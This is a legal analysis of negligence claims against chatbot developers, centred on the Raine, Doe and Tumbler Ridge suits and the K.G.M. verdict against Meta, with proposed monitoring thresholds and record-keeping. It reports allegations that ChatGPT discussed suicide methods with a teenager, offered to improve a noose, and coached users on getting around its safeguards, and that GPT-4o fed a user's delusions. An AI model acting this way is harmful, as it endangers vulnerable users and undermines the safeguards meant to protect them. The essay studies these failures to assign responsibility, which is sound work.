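The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on April 11, 2025, allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's systems detected his crisis and that the company did nothing about it. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late fall he was telling it that he felt lonely and anxious and that the thought of suicide calmed him. According to his parents, ChatGPT was discussing methods with him by January. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from a suicide attempt. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a noose where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. It later offered to help him write a letter to his parents. Hours before his mother found him dead, he uploaded a photograph of a noose, and ChatGPT assessed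 the noose and offered to improve it.

The family's lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They say OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. Discovery would have to establish which of these scores existed at the time and whether any employee saw them.

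The same system allegedly gave the final photograph a self-harm score of 0%. The lawyers also quote OpenAI's claim that the system detects self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with that score. OpenAI could cite the 0% score to argue that its software did not detect the danger that night. The family can answer that a photograph's score should reflect months of earlier messages.

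A series of flags is much better evidence than one. Suppose the software wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. Someone who sends 2,100 harmless messages a week, roughly Adam's alleged rate in April, would get about two false flags. If the errors were independent, the chance of 20 or more in a week would be practically zero. They may not be independent, since a student writing a novel about suicide might trigger flags all week, but a person who read a few of the messages could usually tell whether they were fiction.

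The complaint says that OpenAI did not end the conversations, notify Adam's parents or make ChatGPT direct him to human help. The lawyers say it could also have sent the flagged messages to a human reviewer. They point out that ChatGPT already refused to reproduce copyrighted books. This suggests that ChatGPT could have refused to assess the noose and still kept talking to Adam. It does not show that OpenAI should have ended the conversations, because a user who is refused a book can carry on talking.

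Human review is probably the family's most convincing proposal, because a reviewer could have seen what the separate scores did not show. The claim about notifying his parents faces an unfavorable precedent. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn a patient's parents that she was suicidal, partly to protect confidentiality. But that patient was an adult, and her psychiatrist was not accused of encouraging her suicide.

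OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards.

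The 100 referrals don't contradict the family's account. Nepal and colleagues found that every chatbot they tested recommended help at first, and the important differences came afterwards. Adam's history is more useful to OpenAI than the referrals, because it supports the argument that he might have died anyway. But OpenAI knows about that history from his messages to ChatGPT, which also help the family show that the company had notice of the danger.

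The misuse argument is weaker because a developer should expect a suicidal teenager to try to get around a refusal. *The New York Times* also reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had given Adam the idea of describing his questions as research for a story.

### Threats to other people

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Two months later Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning the victim or calling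 the police.

California later narrowed this duty by statute to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the state's supreme court also found no duty to warn a neighborhood about a young offender who had said he would kill a child there but had not said which one.

*Tarasoff* depended on the special relationship between therapist and patient. No court has found a similar relationship between a chatbot developer and its users, and OpenAI can argue that it can't know hundreds of millions of users the way a therapist knows a patient. But in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant can also owe a duty to protect someone from a third party if it helped create the danger. Plaintiffs therefore have a better chance if they can show that a chatbot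 made its user more dangerous than if they can show only that the developer knew about the danger.

### *Doe v. OpenAI*

Jane Doe, a woman in San Francisco, makes that argument about her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. According to her complaint, filed on April 9, 2026, he came to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. GPT-4o allegedly supported this belief, told him that powerful forces were watching him and rated him "a level 10 in sanity". It also allegedly wrote dozens of reports about Doe, styled as psychological assessments, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

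OpenAI had two chances to intervene. On August 28, 2025, its software detected "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company closed the man's account. It rejected his appeal that day, but restored the account the next day and apologized. A few days later he sent the company a link to one of the reports about Doe. On November 13, Doe reported him by name and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. The man then left her threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a threatening message. In January 2026 the police arrested him on charges including bomb threats, and a court later found him incompetent to stand trial.

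Doe's lawyers rely partly on negligent entrustment, a rule that makes people liable for supplying something dangerous to someone they should know will misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) also cites *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), in which a police officer stopped a car in the middle of a freeway and a truck hit it. The California Supreme Court held that the officer owed the passengers a duty not to expose them to other people's dangerous driving.

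Her November report may be her best evidence, because it alerted OpenAI to an identifiable victim, as in *Tarasoff*. The August ban is weaker evidence because Doe has not seen her former boyfriend's full chat history, so she cannot yet show what the reviewers saw or why they changed their minds. One chat title that alarms her lawyers, "Fetal suffocation calculation", probably referred to his theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy, according to the law professor Eugene Volokh in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Doe would also have to overcome the limits on the duty to avoid emotional harm, since the man does not seem to have injured her physically.

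OpenAI suspended the account on April 8, when Doe's lawyers contacted it. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers the chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A judge deciding this kind of emergency order weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm that waiting could cause, so the order is not a finding that OpenAI was negligent.

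Volokh objected on First Amendment grounds because the order, issued at a hearing where nobody represented the man, restricted his access to a source of information. Volokh noted that OpenAI could have cut off the account voluntarily without raising that problem.

### The shootings in Florida and British Columbia

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. OpenAI argues in the lawsuit over the shooting that it could not have known what he planned, Law360 reported. A year after the shooting, Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena for OpenAI's records, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The records may show whether the company's software had flagged the gunman.

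OpenAI's argument would be strong if the gunman had asked only ordinary questions that seemed sinister after the attack. But if he had clearly described an attack to the chatbot, OpenAI would have to explain why reasonable monitoring would not have found those messages.

In the Canadian case, OpenAI had noticed the attacker's account months before the killings. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five children and a teacher at a school, and finally herself. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI acknowledged that its software had detected her account in June 2025. Human reviewers considered whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not refer it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

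About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police, according to press reports summarized in Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. OpenAI has also said that unannounced police visits can distress young people. That is a legitimate concern, but it is a better reason to require careful review than to wait until an attack is imminent. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, she kept using ChatGPT through other accounts after OpenAI closed that one.

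After the shooting, OpenAI told the minister it had made its criteria more flexible so that they could cover users who do not mention a target, a weapon and a time. It said it would refer the same account to the police today. It also promised the Canadian police a direct contact and better detection of banned users who return. Sam Altman later wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, the German broadcaster DW reported. Under Rule 407, the families can generally use the new criteria only to show that a lower threshold was feasible.

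British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California on September 21, 2026. The province says that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, could have prevented the deaths in Tumbler Ridge (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company.

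The plaintiffs face two serious difficulties. Unless Van Rootselaar named the school or particular people, OpenAI can rely on *Thompson* to argue that there was nobody identifiable to protect. The police also knew about her already. They had visited her home several times over her mental health, and once seized guns there and later returned them. A call in June might have led to another visit and changed nothing eight months later, though it might also have given the police a reason to look for guns again.

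McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports OpenAI's argument that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games. This argument could help OpenAI against claims about what ChatGPT wrote, but it has much less to do with the claim that OpenAI's staff should have called the police. What ChatGPT wrote could still matter for the duty of care, because a chatbot that encouraged violence would have helped create the danger. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* mentions a report in *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards.

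### Privacy and the risk of knowing too much

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and some would stop if they thought a stranger was reading. Monitoring also creates records that can reach people the user didn't expect. Judge Kahn's order gave a man's conversations to the lawyers of the woman he was accused of stalking. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share Van Rootselaar's chat history. OpenAI later failed to keep the logs sealed in court.

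Several methods of monitoring intrude less than having employees browse conversations:

- **Automatic checks with little storage:** Software scores each message and keeps only a count of recent flags for each account. This would be enough to notice a rise like the one alleged in *Raine*, and nobody reads anything until the count passes a threshold.
- **Grouped summaries:** Another model summarizes conversations, removes personal details and shows staff only topics that many users share. Anthropic described a system of this kind, called Clio, in December 2024. It can reveal a new problem, but it will hide rare ones and can't help a particular user.
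- **Samples from volunteers:** Clinicians read conversations without knowing whose they are, as in the Ash study. They can find what the software misses, but volunteers may differ from other users.
- **Reports from users and victims:** These require no scanning at all. They would have helped Doe, but not Adam Raine, whose parents did not know what he was telling ChatGPT.

A developer should probably combine all four and let employees see a user's name only when they have to act. Federal privacy law already allows a service to disclose messages to American authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens someone's life.

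Liability gives developers another reason not to monitor use. OpenAI's position is more awkward in the Tumbler Ridge cases than in the Florida State case partly because its monitoring software worked. If courts treated every flag as proof that a company knew of a danger, the companies that monitored most carefully would face the most liability. Because most flags are false alarms, courts can reduce this problem by judging a company on whether it investigated them sensibly. A developer that switched off its monitoring to avoid learning of dangers would still risk liability, because a plaintiff could argue that it had abandoned a cheap precaution.

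### Reasonable thresholds and response times

No statute or court has set response times for these warnings. The following would be reasonable for a large developer that runs its own app.

| What the developer learns | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One message suggests suicidal thoughts | A careful reply with a crisis referral, without human review | Immediately |
| Repeated flags, or an explicit plan for suicide | Human review, and an alert to a parent or trusted contact where appropriate | Within an hour |
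| A serious threat to a person or place | Review by senior staff, and referral to the police if they find it credible | Within an hour if violence may be near, otherwise within a day |
| A victim's report that names a user | A person reads the report and the relevant conversations, then replies with a decision | Read within a day, decided within three |
| The same dangerous failure in many conversations | New system instructions, a filter or the previous version of the model | Begun within a day |

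OpenAI already aims to review trusted-contact cases within an hour, so it can't easily claim that reviewing reports this quickly is impossible. By Doe's account, it also decided her former boyfriend's appeal the day he made it, so it could have read her report just as quickly.

A developer should let a human reviewer reverse an automatic ban for violence, because many of these bans will be mistakes. But a second person should read the conversations before the reversal and record why the user is safe. A later report from a victim should automatically reopen the case.

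OpenAI's old test for calling the police required a threat to be both credible and imminent. Imminence is a good reason to act faster, but it shouldn't be a requirement for acting, because someone who describes a serious attack in June may carry it out in February. Under the California statute that narrowed *Tarasoff*, a therapist's duty depends on whether the threat is serious and the victim identifiable, and the violence doesn't have to be imminent.

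Judge Hand's formula also supports a lower threshold. At $13 million a life, an attack that kills eight people costs $104 million. Suppose each referral costs $10,000, including officers' time and the distress of people who posed no danger. Referrals would then be worthwhile even if only about one in 10,000 prevented such an attack. The $10,000 is a guess, and police who received thousands of weak tips would investigate each one less carefully. A developer should therefore have reviewers screen out fiction, jokes and vague anger, but they should not need to be sure of an attack before they call the police.

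## What records could show that care was taken

A developer that decides not to call the police about a user may have to explain that decision to a jury years later. The developer doesn't strictly have to prove it was careful, but jurors who have heard a family's evidence will want to know what it did. By then, the employees who reviewed the case may have left or forgotten it.

Records that employees made at the time are also easier to use in court than explanations written for a lawsuit. A plaintiff can usually show the jury a company's own documents. If the company offers the same documents in its defense, they are generally hearsay, and the judge will exclude them unless an exception applies. In litigation over social media addiction, for example, the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) barred Meta from using its own written answers to the plaintiffs' questions as evidence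 of which subsidiaries ran Instagram. The most useful exception to the hearsay rule covers records that a business routinely makes as events happen.

### What each record can prove

| Record | What it helps to prove | What makes it convincing | How it can hurt the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | Which harms the developer foresaw | Staff wrote it before training and gave each hazard a test and an owner | Nobody tested for a listed hazard |
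| Red-team report | Foreseeability, and how carefully the developer tested | The testers were independent of the launch team, and the file has their instructions and full transcripts | Nobody fixed a serious failure |
| Evaluation results with pass marks | Whether the release was a breach | The pass marks predate the results, and the file includes failed runs | The model failed and the developer released it anyway |
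| Release decision and dissents | Breach, and sometimes conscious disregard of a danger | It gives names, reasons and a reply to each objection | Nobody answered an objection |
| Change log | Causation, by showing which version the user had | Software automatically records each change to the model, system instructions and filters | The developer removed a safeguard shortly before the injury |
| Monitoring figures | What the developer knew after release | They estimate missed cases and note what staff did in response | A count kept rising and nobody acted |
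| Incident file | Notice of a danger, and the speed of the response | It has the original complaint, the reviewer's reasons and the time of each step | Nobody read a warning |
| Conversation logs | Causation, and notice about one user | They are complete, include memory and system instructions, and reveal any tampering | They contain what the chatbot wrote |

A threshold that a developer can't explain can look terrible in court. Plaintiffs suing Meta allege that its software automatically deleted posts glorifying self-harm only if it was 94% certain that they broke the rules, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies. That threshold might be defensible if a lower one would have deleted many posts by people describing their recovery, and if human reviewers checked the less certain cases. A developer should record which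 thresholds it considered, how many mistakes of each kind it expected, and why it chose the one it did.

If some reviewers want to call the police and a manager overrules them, a record of the manager's reasons will help the company more than a record of the decision alone. Deleting the objections would be worse, because the reviewers can testify about them.

To test whether a filter would have stopped a particular reply, an expert needs the version of the system that produced it. A developer should therefore keep a change log and copies of retired models, old system instructions and old filters.

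Logs are the hardest records to manage because they are so private. A developer can delete them on a normal schedule, but it has to preserve relevant ones once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it deliberately destroys logs to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell jurors to assume that the logs were unfavorable to the developer. Logs from users who aren't part of the lawsuit can matter too. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. An expert in an injury case could use a similar sample to estimate how often a model encouraged self-harm.

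After the social media verdicts of March 2026, the lawyer Amy Mushahwar advised AI companies that they need "the engineering pipelines to prove the policies", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments*.

### *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*

One of those verdicts is the closest a jury has yet come to judging the kind of negligence that chatbot plaintiffs allege. K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, sued over the design of Instagram and YouTube. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). She blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications for compulsive use that worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

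Her lawyers relied heavily on internal documents. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that one Meta document proposed to "bring them in as tweens" to win over teenagers. A memo recorded that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Meta required users to be at least 13. These documents helped show that Meta wanted to attract tweens and knew children were using the app.

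Meta blamed K.G.M.'s problems on her turbulent home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television, and that she had watched its endless feed of short videos for only about a minute a day on average.

On March 25, jurors answered seven questions about Meta. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked, in substance:

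1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that users would not realize the danger?
5. Did Meta fail to warn adequately of the danger?
6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have given a warning?
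7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

The jury answered yes to all seven questions and also found YouTube liable. Ten of the 12 jurors consistently agreed, after more than 40 hours of deliberation. California requires only nine to agree in a civil case.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. On the damages part of the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form*, jurors also found "clear and convincing evidence" that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. That standard is higher than "more likely than not", and the finding allowed jurors to add $3 million in punitive damages. They split this sum in the same proportions, so Meta owes $4.2 million in total and YouTube $1.8 million.

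The verdict form covered only negligence and failure to warn, although Michigan Public described the verdict as a finding that the apps were defective products. The form had no question on which feature Meta had been careless about or what the company should have done instead, so another company can't tell from the answers whether a limit on autoplay would have been enough.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial on June 9. In her ruling, quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that the design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She also rejected the companies' defenses under Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*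 (2026), and Google has said it will appeal too.

No second Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict. A trial planned for July did not take place because the plaintiff settled with every defendant except Meta and then dropped the suit, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In the next trial, two teenagers settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and then with Snap about a week after jury selection began (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)).

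### How far the verdict applies to chatbots

The day after the verdict, Harrison Dupré (2026) asked in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* whether the verdict might predict the outcome of suits against AI companies. In some ways it might. K.G.M. had other troubles, as most chatbot plaintiffs do, but she still persuaded ten jurors that the apps had contributed substantially to her harm. Her injuries were psychological, so the verdict is encouraging for chatbot users who were not physically hurt. Armstrong Teasdale (2026) observes that her case did not require dozens of technical experts, because it applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to apps that people use every day.

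Kuhl told the jurors to ignore what K.G.M. had watched and read. A jury could hardly do that in a suit over a chatbot that agreed with a user's delusions, because the harm came from the words. OpenAI therefore has a more direct First Amendment argument than Meta had, though Section 230 helps it less. Claims about memory, break reminders or parental alerts are closer to *K.G.M.* because jurors can judge those features without deciding which ideas a chatbot may express.

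Proof of causation would also differ. Everyone who opens Instagram sees much the same endless feed, but a chatbot responds differently to each person. In Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*, free speech lawyer Ari Cohn contrasts speech with cigarettes because the effect of speech is "so varied from individual to individual". That variation is a better reason to examine each case separately than to dismiss them all, because chatbot logs often record exactly what the user received and how they answered. K.G.M. could testify about how the apps affected her, but when a user has died, the logs may be the closest thing to their testimony.

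The Meta documents also described efforts to attract children. Nothing public shows that OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to encourage delusions. Plaintiffs may therefore find it harder to win punitive damages from OpenAI unless they find evidence in discovery that its executives knew of the danger and ignored it.

### Linking the missing precaution to the injury

A jury can find a company negligent and still award nothing if the negligence was not a substantial factor in causing the injury. A jury reached that verdict when a visitor to the Magic Mountain amusement park sued over an injury on a roller coaster called X2, and the California Court of Appeal (2015) found no error.

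Conduct can be a "substantial factor" in causing harm without being the only cause or the main one. But under California's standard jury instruction, it is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. A plaintiff therefore has to name the precaution that the developer left out and show that it would probably have prevented the harm.

In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), three men attacked a delivery worker at a large apartment complex in California. She argued that the owners should have hired daytime guards and repaired the gates. The state's supreme court ruled for the owners because she could not show that a gate would have kept the attackers out. They had not been caught and might have been residents.

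In a chatbot case, a long chain of steps can weaken the link. Suppose that a family says the developer should have alerted a parent, and that the evidence supports these rough estimates:

- the software would have detected the danger (90%);
- a reviewer would have sent an alert (90%);
- the parent would have read it in time (80%); and
- the parent could then have prevented the death (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 39%, which is less than "more likely than not". If the developer missed three such opportunities over several months, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would have succeeded would be about 77%. The real figure would be lower, because a parent who overlooks one alert might also overlook the next. Still, a long record of warnings can help prove causation as well as notice. Some states let patients recover damages for losing a chance of a better outcome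 even if that chance was below 50%, but a California appeals court refused to do so in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991).

Evidence about the particular person can matter more than any of these estimates. K.G.M.'s mother learned about the dangers of social media from *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the apps. She testified that if she had known earlier, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". Kuhl thought this was enough to let a jury decide whether a warning would have helped. Grieving or angry parents may sincerely overestimate how much they would have done, so a developer's figures on how other parents respond to alerts would help both sides.

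If a deployer built the app, the plaintiff also has to work out which company could have taken the precaution. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose graphing the causal links among developers, deployers, users and AI systems, and treating a system's safety architecture as evidence of the care taken in building it. The graph could stop two companies from just blaming each other, but jurors would still need test results to judge whether the safety architecture works.

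### What experiments and clinical studies can add

Courts often distinguish general causation (whether something can cause this kind of injury) from specific causation (whether it did so in this case). Experiments mainly help with general causation.

If *R₁* is the risk with the developer's actual product and *R₀* is the risk with the missing precaution, the share of injuries that the precaution would have prevented is

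(*R₁* − *R₀*) ÷ *R₁*

Suppose 10 in 100,000 comparable users would be seriously injured without a safeguard and 4 with it. The safeguard would prevent 60% of the injuries. If 7 would still be injured, it would prevent only 30%, and a plaintiff would need individual evidence to show that it would probably have prevented their own injury. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law rejected claims that a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, because the plaintiffs' statistics did not show that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

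In 2020, under the code name Project Mercury, Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to company documents quoted in Carrier Management (2025). School districts suing Meta allege that it then called off further work. Meta replies that the method was flawed, according to KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*. One possible weakness is that participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have reported the improvement they expected. But this is a reason to run a better study, and canceling the research left Meta without one.

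Chatbot developers could avoid some of that problem by randomly giving volunteers either a more agreeable or a less agreeable model, without telling them which, and measuring their sleep, loneliness and contact with friends. The trial by OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how much time to spend, so it could not show that heavy use made anyone lonely.

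No researcher could ethically give suicidal people a model known to encourage suicide, but a developer could test a new safeguard by adding it for a randomly chosen half of its users. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 10% in the share of at-risk users who contact a helpline, the developer would need about 3,200 at-risk users in each group. Deaths are far too rare to measure this way, so the plaintiff would still need other evidence that contacting a helpline saves lives.

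After a suicide, clinicians can help with specific causation by interviewing relatives and comparing medical records with the chat logs to establish when symptoms began and what made them worse. If a man was convinced that his mother was spying on him before he used ChatGPT, the chatbot did not create that belief, though it may have strengthened it. Case reports and collections of harmful chats, such as the one behind DelusionEval, can reveal dangers but have no comparison group, so researchers would also have to study similar people who used the same chatbot and stayed well.

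### Discovery, privilege and experts

A developer can't keep a test result from a plaintiff by sending a copy to its lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. In a copyright suit against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to protect notes by a non-lawyer employee who was "just implementing a business compliance policy".

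Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ordered Meta to hand over four documents from 2022 and 2023 in which its researchers discussed lawyers' advice about research on teenagers. Her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* notes that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work to reduce Meta's liability. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which ends attorney-client privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause for this and did not decide that Meta had committed fraud. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In July 2026, the District's highest court declined to overturn the order, the U.S. Chamber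 of Commerce (2026) reports.

A federal magistrate judge reached a different result in June. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that lawyers' advice to alter a slide deck stayed privileged, but that Meta had to produce more versions of the deck. Plaintiffs can learn a lot by comparing drafts, even without seeing the advice. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that in August another federal judge refused to let Meta broadly block a former researcher from testifying that its lawyers had interfered with his work.

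Researchers should finish and date their findings, and lawyers should give their advice in a separate document. Lawyers may correct a researcher who writes "we broke the law" without knowing the law, but they should not change findings such as the number of teenagers in the results.

Rule 407 limits the use of later repairs to prove negligence, but in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that it does not cover a company's investigation of an accident. A plaintiff may therefore be able to use an engineer's report on why a filter failed, even if the rule excludes the new filter. Mark Lanier, K.G.M.'s lawyer, complained that Meta and YouTube had added safety features since testimony began, according to the Tech Oversight Project. These rules are meant to let companies make such improvements without having them used as evidence of fault.

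Before an expert can testify in federal court, the side calling the expert must show the judge that the opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. California judges likewise exclude speculative opinions. In an 87-page ruling, Judge Kuhl let the plaintiffs' experts testify, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (2025). One of them, Bagot, concluded that features such as autoplay could cause the kinds of harm that K.G.M. alleged. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot will probably need at least an engineer to explain the missing precaution and a clinician to explain the injury.

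### The EU's different rules on proof

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It imposes strict liability and covers software and medically recognized psychological injuries. A substantial update to an older model could count as a new product, which the directive would cover.

European courts have traditionally given plaintiffs much less access to a company's files than American discovery does. Under the directive, someone who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

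A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the person suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. If a defect is established and typically causes that kind of injury, the court presumes that it caused this one. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

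A missing test report could therefore hurt a developer's case more in Berlin than in San Francisco. An American plaintiff who gets no report may still have to prove breach with other evidence, unless the judge imposes a penalty. In most EU countries, a developer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defense depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer cannot qualify for it by choosing not to look for defects.

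A developer sued over a chatbot's bad medical advice could still argue that the advice is just information, although the software that generates it is clearly a product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise does not treat information as a product.

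### Whether records punish developers that look

Meta's experience could easily discourage other companies from studying their products. According to a CNBC article that Currier excerpted, Meta began restricting its research teams after the whistleblower Frances Haugen exposed internal findings, and OpenAI and Anthropic later invested heavily in research on the effects of their models. Lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic presumably know which documents the K.G.M. jury saw, and may now consider such research a legal risk.

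The verdict form asked jurors what Meta knew *or should have known*, so a company that never looked for harm can still be negligent. Outsiders also produce evidence that the company can't suppress. In New Mexico, where a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety, the state relied partly on academic research, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026).

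This reply is right about liability but incomplete. Proving what a company should have known takes experts and money, while using an internal memo costs the plaintiff very little. The difference between knowing and not knowing is greater for punitive damages. Kuhl upheld them because she found evidence of "willful and conscious disregard" for young users' safety, as quoted in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). A company that didn't know about a risk is harder to accuse of consciously disregarding it, unless the plaintiff can prove that the company deliberately avoided finding out.

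Developers can reduce the danger by acting on what they find and not contradicting it in public. A bad test result would be much less damaging as evidence if the developer had fixed the problem and disclosed it honestly. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, told CNBC that the internal research seemed to conflict with how the company portrayed itself. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that Meta and TikTok told European regulators less about risk than their internal data showed.

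A legal privilege for safety research would go further, but it could leave injured people without evidence they need. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect the minutes of a shipping company's safety meetings, reasoning that companies have plenty of other reasons to hold such meetings. Aviation has a better compromise. Plaintiffs generally can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a damages suit, but they can use the facts it collected. A similar rule could protect an independent panel's opinion about a death linked to a chatbot while leaving the logs and test results available.

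Lawmakers could also change the incentives. Mukherjee and Chang cite the law professor Jennifer Arlen, who argues that a corporation's criminal liability should depend partly on how much it invested in monitoring and policing itself. For chatbots, this could mean lower penalties for a developer that found and disclosed a danger, while the victim would still receive full compensation. Safe harbors offer a stronger reward, but mandatory outside audits may be the most reliable option, because every developer would then have test results and none could gain an advantage by not looking for dangers.

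### A safety case for one harm

A developer can record why it thought a release was safe in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Test results and logs alone do not show this reasoning. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

A developer that wants to release a new model in its own app for adults might argue in a safety case that the risk of the app encouraging self-harm is low enough to justify the release. The table lists the main claims, the evidence for them and the findings that would undermine them.

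| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely encourages self-harm, even after hundreds of messages | Tests with long conversations and users who refuse help, checked by clinicians | Real conversations differ greatly from the tests |
| The app's filter catches most of the remaining failures | Tests of the complete app with its actual settings | The model and the filter miss the same coded language |
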